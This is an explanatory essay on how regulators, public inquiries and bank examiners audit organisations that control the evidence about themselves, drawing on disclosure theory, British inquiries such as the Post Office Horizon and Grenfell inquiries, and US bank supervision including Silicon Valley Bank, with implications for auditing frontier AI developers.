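# How regulators and inquiries audit firms that control the evidence, and what this means for frontier AI developers

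## Why an auditor may depend on the firm it audits

In an external audit, people who do not work for an organisation examine it for others who will rely on the result, such as a regulator, a lender, a parliament or the public. Accountants audit a company's books, government examiners audit banks, and outside evaluators have begun to audit frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

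The audited firm holds most of what these auditors need to know. Its staff wrote the records, know which system holds them, can read the abbreviations and know what was never entered. The auditor arrives with little of this knowledge and gets most of it by asking the people whose work is being audited.

Firms often answer auditors more freely if their answers stay confidential, and auditors often agree to this. The result is a closed audit, which keeps the evidence, and sometimes the findings, from the public. Closed audits have been used in British public inquiries, bank supervision, nuclear power, the inspection of accounting firms, the vetting of Huawei's code, the reviews of Facebook ordered by regulators, and most recently the examination of OpenAI and Anthropic.

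The public can miss information about a firm because the firm keeps it from the auditor (an access limit) or because the auditor does not publish it (a publication limit). Either limit can spoil a report by itself. A report based on a tenth of the relevant records covers only that tenth, even if the auditor publishes every finding. When an auditor who saw everything publishes only that the firm passed, readers cannot tell whether the firm is good or the auditor was lenient. Easing the access limit can also tighten the publication limit, because auditors often have to promise confidentiality to get better access.

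An auditor has compelled access when a legal power backs its demand for evidence and refusal carries a penalty. Access is voluntary when the firm grants it by agreement, and the firm can later narrow or withdraw it. Compelled access does less to reduce an auditor's dependence on the firm when the auditor does not know what to ask for. Suppose an investigator orders a firm to hand over all its "incident reports", but the engineers log their failures as "tickets" in a different database. The firm can obey the order without handing over anything useful. If the investigator instead demands every document that mentions a failure, the firm may produce two million pages, and the investigator then needs its help to find the forty that matter. The penalty does not help much here, because the investigator must show that something is missing before imposing it.

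Voluntary access has the same weakness, and the firm can also end the arrangement if it dislikes the direction of the questions. The advantage of voluntary access is that willing engineers will explain things that no legal order would have covered.

### What a clean sample is worth

A calculation shows how much this dependence weakens an audit. Suppose a firm has 1,000 incident records, and the auditor thinks it equally likely that ten are serious or that none are. The auditor has time to read 100 and picks them at random.

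If ten records are serious, the chance that the sample misses the first is 900 in 1,000. If it does, the chance that it also misses the second is 899 in 999, and so on down to 891 in 991 for the tenth. Multiplying these chances gives about 0.347, so the sample misses all ten about 35% of the time and catches at least one about 65% of the time.

Suppose there are 2,000 such audits, 1,000 at firms with ten serious records and 1,000 at firms with none. The sample comes back clean at 347 of the firms with serious records and at all 1,000 of the others. A clean sample therefore comes from a firm with serious records in 347 of 1,347 cases, so reading a tenth of the files and finding nothing lowers the auditor's suspicion from 50% to about 26%.

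The calculation assumed that the firm left the files alone. Suppose instead that any firm with serious records would certainly have removed them before the auditor came, and that the auditor has no independent count to show that any were missing. All 2,000 samples are then clean, including the 1,000 from bad firms, so the auditor's suspicion is still 50% after reading 100 files.

Suppose instead that a bad firm would have removed the records with probability one half. Of the 1,000 bad firms, 500 have removed them and are certain to pass. About 173 of the other 500 pass by luck. That makes 673 clean samples from bad firms and 1,000 from good ones, so the probability that a firm with a clean sample is bad falls only to 673 in 1,673, or about 40%.

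Reading more files helps a good deal in the honest case and hardly at all in the others:

| Records the auditor reads | Bad firm never removes records | Removes them half the time | Always removes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| 300 | 3% | 34% | 50% |
| All of them | 0% | 33% | 50% |

The figures show how much suspicion remains after a clean result. In the middle column it never falls below one third, however long the auditor works, because the 500 firms that cleaned their files pass every test of those files. Evidence about whether records were removed would lower it, such as gaps in serial numbers, a backup the firm does not control, or a former employee who remembers the ten incidents.

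The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, distinguishes two sources of error. Sampling risk is the chance that a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion from the one a full check would have given, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers everything else that can go wrong. The PCAOB warns that an auditor may check every transaction and still miss a material misstatement, which can happen when the firm has cleaned the records before the auditor sees them.

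### Silence as bad news

An auditor may not need to search so hard, according to an argument in economics, because a firm facing a sufficiently suspicious reader will volunteer the truth. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained this with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but cannot lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and prints the true number.

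In what economists call unravelling, the seller with the best goods discloses their quality to avoid being taken for average. This lowers the average quality among sellers who are still silent, which gives the next best seller a reason to disclose, and so on.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for what he called persuasion games, which he meant to cover, among other cases, a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. The interested party in his model holds several pieces of data and may report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport any. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by acting differently, the reader treats whatever is missing with "extreme skepticism", and the interested party's best response is to disclose everything relevant. An auditor who applied this result would announce in advance that they will assume the worst about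 anything the firm does not show.

The result depends on a strong assumption, which both authors acknowledged. Grossman's buyers know that the seller knows the number of apples, and Milgrom wrote that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". An auditor can rarely verify that statement and usually gets an attestation instead, a formal statement by the firm that something is true (here, that the file is complete). The attestation's value depends on how much a false one would harm the firm.

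Milgrom also considered a reader who can take in only a limited number of items. The interested party shows its most favourable ones, and the reader can infer only that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If an auditor has time for 100 records and lets the firm choose them, the firm will show the 100 most favourable to it, which is a good reason to insist on random selection.

The best-known reply to the unravelling argument came four years later. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as forecasts of annual earnings, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. One answer, as Verrecchia (2001) explains in *Essays on Disclosure*, is that outsiders may doubt whether the manager has the information, so a firm with bad news can pass for a firm with no news. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence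 Spaces* (2019) states more exactly that unravelling fails when readers are unsure how much evidence the firm has and the firm cannot prove that it lacks any. The second half of that condition also matters for fairness, because an honest firm that never had any evidence cannot prove that it had none.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose 1,000 firms have true safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a random half of them have measured their scores. A firm that has measured may disclose its score or claim that it never measured. The 500 firms that never measured have nothing to disclose, and their true scores average 50. Of the 500 that did measure, the roughly 207 scoring below about 41 also disclose nothing, and their scores average about 21. Together, the 707 silent firms average about 41, so a sensible reader assumes that a silent firm scores 41, and a firm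 scoring below that has no reason to disclose. The reader's scepticism therefore brings out the good and middling results but not the bad ones, which an audit is meant to find.

The cut-off score below which firms stay silent falls as the chance *p* that a firm has measured its score rises. The cut-off is 100 × √(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *p*)), which gives 24 at *p* = 0.9 and still 9 at *p* = 0.99, so even slight doubt about whether evidence exists protects the worst firms. A legal duty to measure, and to keep the measurements, may therefore help an auditor more than a wider power to demand documents, because a firm under that duty cannot plausibly say it never measured, and saying so would admit a breach.

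Reliable dates on records also help an auditor, but only to a limited extent. In *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, Kolb and Zhou (2026) modelled a sender who receives one piece of evidence, at an unpredictable time, about a condition that changes. When the reader can verify the evidence's date, the sender discloses good news immediately and withholds bad news until it is too old to worsen the reader's current opinion. Without dates, the sender may withhold good news and later present it as new. If a bad condition is permanent, however, the sender never discloses bad news, with or without dates. This suggests that dates mostly help an auditor judge how old favourable evidence is, and do not lead a firm to disclose proof of a lasting defect.

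Real readers are also more trusting than those in the theory. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they had repeated feedback on their guesses. A professional auditor may do better than these receivers, but a member of the public who reads one audit report a year and seldom learns whether it was right probably does not.

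### Reasons for privacy and for publicity

Auditors have respectable reasons to promise silence, even though it is useful to a firm with something to hide.

One reason for confidentiality is candour. An engineer who expects her words to appear in a newspaper will say less, and a firm that expects a lawsuit will have its lawyers answer for her. Another reason is to protect trade secrets. Verrecchia thought the cost of revealing proprietary information was arguably the most compelling of the costs that lead firms to withhold information, and wanting to keep a design from competitors is no sign of misconduct. Confidentiality also matters for security when a report describes a weakness the firm has not yet fixed, because the description would help attackers as well as the public. Finally, confidentiality can be fairer to the accused, because early findings are sometimes wrong and a person named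 in a draft may have a good answer that nobody has heard yet.

These are mostly reasons to limit publication. They are much weaker reasons to limit the auditor's access, because an auditor who can keep a secret can read trade secrets without harming anyone. A firm that cites confidentiality to withhold material from the auditor is also assuming that the auditor leaks or works for a competitor, which is sometimes true.

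The reasons for keeping findings private also last for different lengths of time. The security reason lapses once the firm has repaired the weakness, and the fairness reason weakens once the accused have replied. The need for candour lasts longer, because future witnesses will look at how the auditor treated earlier ones. Some regimes therefore use conditional publication, under which findings stay private unless a stated event occurs, such as a missed repair deadline.

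A firm that expects an audit's findings to be published has a reason to behave well before the auditor arrives, and other firms can learn from the findings what the auditor will not accept. Publication also lets outsiders correct mistakes, since former staff, customers and rival engineers know things that the auditor does not. Their corrections are most useful when the auditor relied heavily on the firm for information, because the auditor is then likely to err in the firm's favour. Publication also helps outsiders notice when an auditor has grown too close to the firm. An auditor who has worked beside the same managers for years, and who may want the next contract or a job, can become lenient without noticing it, and nobody else will notice if the report is private.

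A firm may also hold a redaction right, a right to have specified information removed from the published report. If the report marks each redaction, readers know that something was removed and can ask why, though the firm may have an innocent reason. Unmarked redactions leave readers in the same position as Dye's investors, unable to tell whether the auditor found nothing or was barred from reporting what it found. The report can also list what the auditor asked for and did not get, which allows the public to be as sceptical as Grossman's buyers. Such a list can usually leave out the secrets themselves.

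## British public inquiries: powers to compel evidence and hearings in private

In Britain, a public inquiry is an investigation set up by a government minister after a disaster or scandal, usually chaired by a serving or retired judge. It establishes what happened and recommends changes, but it cannot rule on civil or criminal liability. Its main subject is often an organisation that holds most of the evidence about its own conduct, such as a police force, a ministry or a state-owned company. Despite the name, a public inquiry may hear evidence in public, in private, or partly in each, as Ireton notes in *How Public is a Public Inquiry?*.

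### Evidence under the Inquiries Act

Inquiries under the *Inquiries Act 2005* have the strongest powers. Under section 21, the chair may send anyone a notice requiring them to give evidence in person or in writing, produce documents that relate to the inquiry's subject, or hand over any other object for testing. This covers documents under a person's control, including those they have a right to possess but do not hold. A firm must therefore produce records kept on a contractor's computers if it has a right to get them back.

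The recipient of a notice may object that it cannot comply or that the demand is unreasonable, and the chair rules on the objection. In judging reasonableness, the chair must consider how important the information is likely to be. The chair's role matters because a firm that could decide for itself what was relevant could withhold almost anything. In 2023, the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, challenged a notice from the Covid-19 inquiry demanding Boris Johnson's notebooks and WhatsApp messages. The department wanted to remove passages it considered irrelevant, but the court dismissed its challenge, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson.

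Under section 35, anyone who disobeys a notice without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, as does anyone who intentionally conceals, alters or destroys a document they know is relevant. The maximum fine is £1,000, a trivial sum for a large firm. A court may also impose a prison term of less than a year, which is a greater concern for individuals. Kingsley Napley, another law firm, describes how Johnny Mercer, a witness at the inquiry into British special forces in Afghanistan, risked jail by repeatedly refusing to name his sources.

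Few requests lead to a dispute of this kind. According to the official notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005*, an inquiry will usually ask informally first, and in past inquiries people complied with the vast majority of informal requests. That record does not count the documents that people left out, so it does not show that inquiries received everything they asked for.

The main limit on an inquiry's power to compel evidence is section 22 of the Inquiries Act 2005, under which an inquiry cannot demand anything that a civil court could not. A firm may therefore withhold confidential advice from its lawyers, and a witness may refuse to answer a question if the answer might incriminate them. The government may also claim public interest immunity, which protects documents whose release would harm the public interest, for instance by exposing intelligence sources.

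Section 18 of the Act requires the chair to take reasonable steps to let the public and reporters follow the hearings and see the evidence. Under section 19, a minister may restrict this access with a restriction notice, and the chair may do so with a restriction order. Either must consider whether the restriction would hinder the inquiry in calming public concern, what harm it would prevent, what promises of confidentiality already cover the information, and whether openness would cause delay or expense. The harms listed in the Act include death, damage to national security and the release of commercially sensitive information, so a private firm can ask for secrecy too. Under the Omagh Bombing Inquiry's *Protocol on applications for restriction orders*, for example, an organisation that wants to keep a document private must apply to the chair. The inquiry ordinarily publishes all the evidence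 shown at its hearings.

Restrictions on disclosure last indefinitely unless they contain an end date or someone relaxes them. After the inquiry ends, only the minister can relax them. Ireton objects to how much of this ministers control. The minister who sets up an inquiry usually heads the department closest to its subject, and she argues that any appearance of ministerial interference reduces public trust in the inquiry.

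Section 23 covers information whose release might damage the economy. If the Crown, the Bank of England or either of the two main financial regulators asks for secrecy on this ground, the inquiry must keep the information private unless the public interest in revealing it outweighs the risk to the economy. The inquiry panel can still read the information.

The coroner investigating Alexander Litvinenko's death asked for a statutory inquiry because, unlike an inquest, it could hear evidence in secret. Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer, died in London in 2006 after swallowing radioactive polonium. The coroner, Sir Robert Owen, began an inquest, and the government claimed public interest immunity over some of the documents. Owen rejected part of the claim, and the foreign secretary challenged him in court, as the New Law Journal reported in *Inquest* (2013). If the immunity claim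 succeeded, Owen would have to reach a conclusion without the documents, so he requested the inquiry. The home secretary refused, and Litvinenko's widow sued. According to Counsel magazine, the court held that the refusal had no rational basis.

Owen then chaired the inquiry. He heard the secret evidence with his own legal team and the government's lawyers present, but without the widow or the press. His 2016 report concluded that Russia's security service had probably directed the killing and that President Putin had probably approved it. The public can check the considerable open evidence for these conclusions, but has to trust Owen about what the secret evidence added. The alternative was an inquest, in which he could not have used the secret evidence.

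### Inquiries that rely on consent

A minister may also set up an inquiry outside the Act, but it must rely on voluntary access. *Lewis v Secretary of State for Health & Anor* concerned one of these, the Redfern Inquiry, which investigated the analysis of human tissue at British nuclear facilities. It worked in private and could not order anyone to hand over documents. Nicholas Lewis, a doctor whose company provided occupational health services, asked the court whether he could give the inquiry dead workers' medical records without breaching his duty of confidence to them. The court allowed it, with safeguards. A statutory inquiry could have sent him a notice, giving him a legal duty to disclose the records that he could have set against his duty of confidence. Powers to compel evidence can therefore help witnesses who, like Lewis, are willing to cooperate. A firm's engineers are often in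 a similar position because they have usually signed confidentiality agreements.

Ireton reports a concern that ministers sometimes choose a non-statutory inquiry to restrict public scrutiny. In 2004–5, the government gave a parliamentary committee five reasons for taking evidence in private: national security, legal and commercial confidentiality, personal privacy, the distress of witnesses, and speed. Others have also argued that witnesses speak more frankly in private. English courts reached different results in two cases where ministers wanted an inquiry held in private.

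### Wagstaff and Persey

In January 2000 a jury convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor, of murdering 15 of his patients. The health secretary announced an inquiry and decided it would sit in private. According to *R v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Associated Newspapers*, a case note from 5RB, a barristers' chambers specialising in media law, his reasons were that a private inquiry would be quicker and witnesses would be more candid. Relatives of the victims and several media companies challenged the decision, and in July 2000 the court struck it down as irrational, which in English law means that no reasonable minister could have made it. Lawyers know the case as *Wagstaff*, after one of the applicants.

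Ireton quotes the four advantages that Lord Justice Kennedy found in public evidence. Witnesses are less likely to exaggerate or to pass responsibility to others. People who read or hear the testimony come forward with new information. Seeing an inquiry conducted openly helps restore the public's confidence, and leaks are unlikely to distort the reporting. The court also saw no tangible reason to think that a public inquiry would lose significant evidence, according to the Law Gazette's summary, and thought that a firm chair could prevent delay. The minister had also said that privacy would protect the families, but he had not asked them whether they wanted it.

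Kennedy's first two advantages concern the quality of the evidence, so they directly answer the argument about candour. A witness in a closed room can blame a colleague who never hears the accusation and so never replies. However, the judges were relying on experience and common sense, and had no measurements of what witnesses say in public and in private. The Shipman inquiry went on to sit in public and concluded that Shipman had killed 215 people. It evidently obtained a great deal of evidence, but nobody can say what a private inquiry would have obtained.

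*Persey* followed in March 2002. The government had set up three inquiries into the previous year's epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease in British livestock. The Independent's *Foot-and-mouth inquiries to be heard in private* reported that they would have no power to compel evidence on oath, and that the minister, Margaret Beckett, expected them to be quicker and cheaper than a full public inquiry. Farming and countryside groups, supported by media organisations, relied on *Wagstaff* to challenge the decision to sit in private, and lost. 5RB's *R (Persey) v Secretary of State for Environment Food and Rural Affairs* reports that the court held that the government could choose privacy for speed and efficiency, and that the right to freedom of expression did not oblige it to open the hearings. The court also said that the published reports would in any case tell the public more than it already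 knew.

The outcomes of *Wagstaff* and *Persey* are compatible. In *Wagstaff*, Shipman had murdered his patients, their families wanted to hear the evidence, and the minister had weak reasons for keeping them out. The foot-and-mouth inquiries in *Persey* were mainly about how to manage the next epidemic, and a quick inquiry was of some use to farmers. The legal principles are harder to reconcile. In *Wagstaff* the court found "what really amounted to a presumption" that a public inquiry would sit in public. The case summary *Regina (Persey and Others) v Secretary of State for Environment* records a conflicting view, that courts should look at each case with no presumption either way. On the same day, in *Regina (Howard and Another) v Secretary of State for Health*, Mr Justice Scott Baker held that *Wagstaff* had created no general principle. 5RB considers that *Persey* undermined *Wagstaff*,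 which seems right. Parliament has since put a presumption of openness into section 18 of the Inquiries Act 2005, but a minister can avoid it by setting up the inquiry outside the Act.

*Persey* therefore does little to support the claim about candour, since the court relied on speed. While the case was in court, Public Finance (2002) reported a leaked memo by the chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, which gives some evidence of what officials wanted. According to the memo, officials from the former agriculture ministry feared that a public inquiry would make them "the fall guys" and that nobody would look hard enough at the Cabinet Office and Downing Street. Officials who expect unfair blame may well speak more freely in private. But privacy would also protect officials who deserved the blame, and an outsider cannot tell which kind asked for it.

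The closed inquiries still heard from many people. The Lessons to be Learned Inquiry's *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001 Inquiry Report* records 576 written submissions, visits to many of the worst-hit regions, public meetings, and discussions with more than 200 representatives of organisations. An inquiry into an epidemic can learn a lot this way because thousands of farmers and vets saw what happened, but it would have learned much less if the events had taken place inside a single company's computers.

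### The Post Office and its documents

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry examined events that took place largely inside computers. The Post Office is a state-owned company, and self-employed subpostmasters run most of its branches. From 1999 they had to use Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system, which sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office made subpostmasters repay the supposed losses and prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting. In the company's closing statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), its barrister called the scandal "the most widespread miscarriage of justice in British legal history".

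Well before the inquiry, 555 subpostmasters suing the Post Office had trouble getting Fujitsu's Known Error Log, in which engineers had described faults in Horizon and how to deal with them. The Post Office's side first questioned whether the log existed, then argued that it was irrelevant, and then said that it belonged to Fujitsu and was outside the Post Office's control. The subpostmasters had never seen the log, so they could not easily refute any of this. They eventually got it, and it was important evidence at the 2019 trial, after which the judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls.

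The government set up the inquiry in September 2020 under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge. It had no statutory powers, so Williams relied on cooperation for about the first eight months. The main campaign group of subpostmasters refused to take part because the inquiry could not compel the Post Office or Fujitsu to produce anything. After the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, the government converted the inquiry into a statutory one in June, as section 15 of the *Inquiries Act 2005* permits.

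Williams's new powers did not give him a complete record. In May 2023 a member of the public used a freedom of information request to obtain old Post Office guidance that told investigators to classify suspects using racist terms. The inquiry was examining how the Post Office had investigated subpostmasters, but the company had not given it this document. Williams called a hearing on disclosure for early July. That week, just before Gareth Jenkins, a former Fujitsu engineer, was due to testify, the Post Office told the inquiry that it had nearly 5,000 more documents that might be relevant. Williams postponed Jenkins's evidence.

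Jenkins was a central witness. The Post Office had relied on his expert evidence in prosecutions, and in 2013 one of its barristers warned the company that he had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of. The inquiry could question lawyers about such advice because the Post Office had waived its legal privilege. Section 22 would have allowed the Post Office to withhold the advice, so the inquiry obtained some of its most important evidence through voluntary disclosure.

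The documents were late partly for technical reasons. The Post Office's lawyers and contractors were searching a very large archive across many systems. Their search terms missed relevant papers, and their method of removing duplicate files left others unread. Williams responded by announcing that he would issue future demands as section 21 notices, under threat of prosecution. He also made the people responsible for the searches explain them under oath at further public hearings in September 2023 and January 2024.

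The second measure was probably more useful. To prosecute, Williams would have had to show that the Post Office had no reasonable excuse, and a firm that has searched badly can still say that it searched. The inquiry could learn where documents might still be missing by asking witnesses where they had looked, which words they had searched for and which systems they had left out. The document about racist classifications supports Kennedy's point about publicity, because an outsider who was following the scandal found it when a judge with statutory powers had not received it.

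Later in 2023 the Post Office found several hundred thousand more emails, and Williams postponed Jenkins's testimony again. Jenkins testified in June 2024, almost a year late. Whether the company had concealed documents or lost track of them, the subpostmasters waited just as long, and some died before the inquiry finished.

### Grenfell: fear of prosecution and witnesses abroad

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry examined a 2017 fire in a London block of flats, which killed 72 people, while police investigated possible crimes. In early 2020, shortly before the inquiry was due to question people from the firms that had refurbished the building, several of them indicated that they would refuse to answer in case they incriminated themselves. The chair, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, asked the attorney general, the government's chief legal adviser, for an undertaking to protect them. She agreed that prosecutors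 would not use a person's oral evidence to the inquiry against that person. The undertaking did not protect companies or cover existing documents, and a witness who lied could still face prosecution.

The witnesses then gave evidence in public, some of them for days. They had feared prison more than publicity, and the undertaking reduced their fear of prison. This suggests that frank testimony does not always require a private hearing. Some survivors and bereaved relatives disliked the undertaking because they worried that it would make convictions harder to obtain. A regulator that offered the same protection to a company's engineers would have to accept a similar risk, although it could still use the company's documents against the company.

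Moore-Bick's Grenfell Tower inquiry had no practical way to punish witnesses outside the country who refused to attend. The tower's cladding panels came from the French subsidiary of Arconic, an American manufacturer. Several of the subsidiary's current or former staff, including Claude Wehrle, a technical manager, declined to attend, citing a French law that restricts the disclosure of commercial information for use in foreign proceedings. The inquiry had many of the company's emails, including Wehrle's messages about poor results in fire tests, and its lawyers presented these in public, but they could not ask him what he had meant or whom else he had told.

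### A duty of candour

When an inquiry issues a section 21 notice, the burden is on the inquiry to ask for the right evidence. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill would move some of that burden to the organisation under investigation. The bill is known as the Hillsborough Law, after a 1989 crush at a football stadium in Sheffield that killed 97 people. The police blamed drunken supporters (AP, 2026), and the first inquest found in 1991 that the deaths were accidental. That finding stood until 2012, when an independent panel, after examining previously secret documents, exposed the police's mistakes and their attempts to cover them up.

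The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) set out the two stages of the new duty. Public authorities and officials who think that their acts may be relevant to an investigation, or who have relevant information, would first have to notify the investigation without waiting for a request. They would then have to provide the information and help it directs them to give, promptly and without favouring their own position. Failure to comply could bring criminal penalties. The duty would cover statutory inquiries, coroners' investigations and non-statutory inquiries set up by ministers, so an inquiry like the first version of Williams's would no longer depend entirely on goodwill. Its exemptions for sensitive and privileged information mirror those in the 2005 Act.

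A duty to be frank would deal with one weakness of compelled access. An official who knows that an engineers' fault log exists could not stay silent just because the inquiry had asked for it under the wrong name. The Institute for Government (2025), a think tank, expects the law to make disclosure quicker if it succeeds, but says it will not solve the wider problems with inquiries by itself. The duty would also help less when an organisation does not know what is in its own archive, because it does not improve keyword searches. Some of the Post Office's failures were of this kind.

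The government introduced the bill on 16 September 2025, according to Westminster Brief's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*. An argument over the intelligence services then delayed it until ministers agreed to include them, with a secure process for information that could affect national security. The House of Commons approved the bill unanimously in July 2026, and AP expected the House of Lords to follow within weeks. But UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page, last updated on 26 November 2026, still lists it as a bill and gives a Lords text of 21 October as the current version.

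The duty would cover some private firms. Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* explains that it extends to organisations with a "relevant public responsibility" for the incident under investigation, including those that provide services under a direct contract with a public authority and those with connected health and safety responsibilities. The government gives the example of a company that supplies a public authority with software whose defects seriously harm members of the public, as in the Horizon case. Fujitsu would fit that description closely, and an AI developer whose model helped a ministry decide benefit claims might fit it too. If the same developer's model caused harm through a product sold directly to consumers, the duty would probably not apply unless the developer had health and safety responsibilities connected with the incident. Without the duty, an inquiry would have to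 rely on section 21 notices.

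## Bank supervision: examiners inside the bank and findings kept secret

Bank examiners start work years before a public inquiry, which usually begins after the damage is done. They have legal power to read almost all of a bank's records, and they share their findings with very few people. Anthropic has compared its outside evaluators to bank examiners.

Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits up to $250,000. State regulators share supervision of state-chartered banks.

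### How an examination works

The biggest banks have examiners assigned to them all year. The OCC has long kept resident examiners in the offices of the largest national banks, and the Federal Reserve gives each large firm a dedicated team. Much of the team's work is continuous monitoring, which means meeting regularly with managers and reading the internal reports they use to run the bank.

The team also examines particular subjects in depth, such as how the bank would raise cash in a crisis. In some of these examinations, called horizontal examinations, examiners ask several banks the same questions at once. They can then see when one bank's assumptions differ from the others', which they might never learn from that bank's files alone.

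Examiners typically begin with a list of the documents they want, such as board minutes, audit reports and loan files. Obstructing an examination is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of five years, and making a false entry in a bank's books to deceive examiners carries up to 30 years. Both penalties are far heavier than any available to a British inquiry.

No team can check every loan, so examiners first review how the bank manages its own risks. They ask whether the board sets limits, whether a risk department independent of the traders enforces them, and whether internal auditors check both. Where these controls work, examiners rely on some of the bank's own results and test a sample, but if the controls look weak, they investigate further, for instance by rereading loan files or questioning the assumptions in a model. This saves a great deal of time, but examiners will check a bank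 less if its controls look better than they are.

The examiners then rate the bank. The main system, CAMELS, covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, explains that examiners score each from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and add an overall score that is not an average of the six. Supervisory action generally becomes more severe as the scores worsen. Large holding companies, which own the banks, get ratings under a separate system.

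Examiners list any problems in a letter to the bank as "matters requiring attention" or, if they are urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention". The bank must fix each problem, and the finding stays open until the examiners accept the fix. If the bank does not improve, the regulator can negotiate a private agreement called a memorandum of understanding, and after that it can issue a formal order, which it must normally publish.

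Examiners who work inside a bank can still miss important information. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives run from London, although it had dozens of OCC examiners on site. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the bank had left the portfolio out of its routine reports to the OCC and answered questions with general assurances. The OCC also failed to notice when some regular reports stopped arriving.

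Resident examiners can also grow too close to the bank. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and he found that its staff deferred too readily to the banks. Federal law makes senior examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined. This addresses the most obvious temptation, to go easy on a future employer, but not the influence of friendship or habit.

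### Confidential supervisory information

Examiners' findings belong to the regulator. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (12 CFR Part 261; eCFR, 2020) defines confidential supervisory information to include examination reports, supervisory letters, requests for documents and anything derived from them. A bank may share this material with its directors, staff, lawyers and auditors, and with contractors who have agreed in writing to protect it, but not with its depositors or shareholders. Outsiders who want the information must show a substantial need that outweighs the need for confidentiality.

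The rule does not cover documents that the bank wrote for its own business, unless they reveal supervisory information. A bank can therefore disclose that its deposits come from a few large customers, but not that its examiners have criticised it for this.

The rule also prevents the unravelling described by Grossman and Milgrom, in which buyers assume the worst about a seller who says nothing. A bank may not advertise an excellent rating, so depositors can infer nothing from a bank's silence. This is deliberate, because if good banks could publish their ratings, the banks that stayed silent would soon face runs.

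In lawsuits, regulators can also withhold material under the bank examination privilege, which the courts developed. In 1992 a federal appeals court in Washington considered the privilege when shareholders sought regulators' papers about their bank. The court accepted that supervision depends on frank and continual exchanges between a bank and its examiners. But it limited the privilege to regulators' opinions and recommendations, excluding purely factual material, and allowed judges to override it for good cause. The privilege belongs to the regulator, so a bank cannot waive it.

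A separate statute, 12 USC 1828(x), lets a bank give privileged legal papers to a bank regulator as part of supervision and still withhold them from everyone else. Ordinarily, a firm that shows a lawyer's letter to one outsider risks losing the right to withhold it from others, including people who are suing the firm. The Post Office had no such protection, so it had to choose between keeping its lawyers' warnings from the Horizon inquiry and making them public.

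The American statute removes banks' best reason for refusing to give examiners such papers, and the public loses nothing, since it would not have seen them anyway. The statute does not settle whether examiners can demand the papers. Regulators have claimed that they can, and banks' lawyers have disputed it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Its holding company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when the bank failed. Most of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, and it had put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

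On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. Together, these withdrawals would have taken about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

Examiners had found many problems by then. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review counts 31 open safety-and-soundness findings, about triple the number at similar firms. According to the Federal Reserve's list, twelve required immediate attention, and the oldest dated from June 2019. Thirteen concerned technology, data or information security, six concerned liquidity, and one concerned the modelling of interest-rate risk.

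Examiners gave the bank ratings that were much more favorable than their findings. From 2017 to 2021 they rated it 2, or "satisfactory", on every component except liquidity, which they rated 1, or "strong". In November 2021 a new team issued six findings on liquidity and considered the problems fundamental, but its members doubted whether they could lower a rating so soon after colleagues had confirmed it. Examiners first downgraded the bank in August 2022, when they cut its management and overall ratings to 3. They lowered the liquidity rating only to 2, which is still satisfactory. They planned to cut the market-risk rating too, but the bank failed before they had finished.

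Enforcement was just as slow. The regulators spent more than seven months drafting a memorandum of understanding and never delivered it. In 2021 staff had told the bank to expect another memorandum, on technology, but dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it.

Staff who spoke to the reviewers described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising them. They also usually sought agreement from Washington before changing a rating. Scheduled supervision hours at SVB fell by over 40% between 2017 and 2020 while the bank was growing quickly.

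Examiners sometimes adopted the bank's own description of its problems. From July 2022, Silicon Valley Bank repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive a loss of deposits. Managers called the shortfall "operational", and so did the supervisors. According to the Federal Reserve, the shortfall broke a liquidity regulation, and supervisors should have demanded that the bank fix it immediately. Managers also switched to less cautious assumptions in the test, which hid part of the problem.

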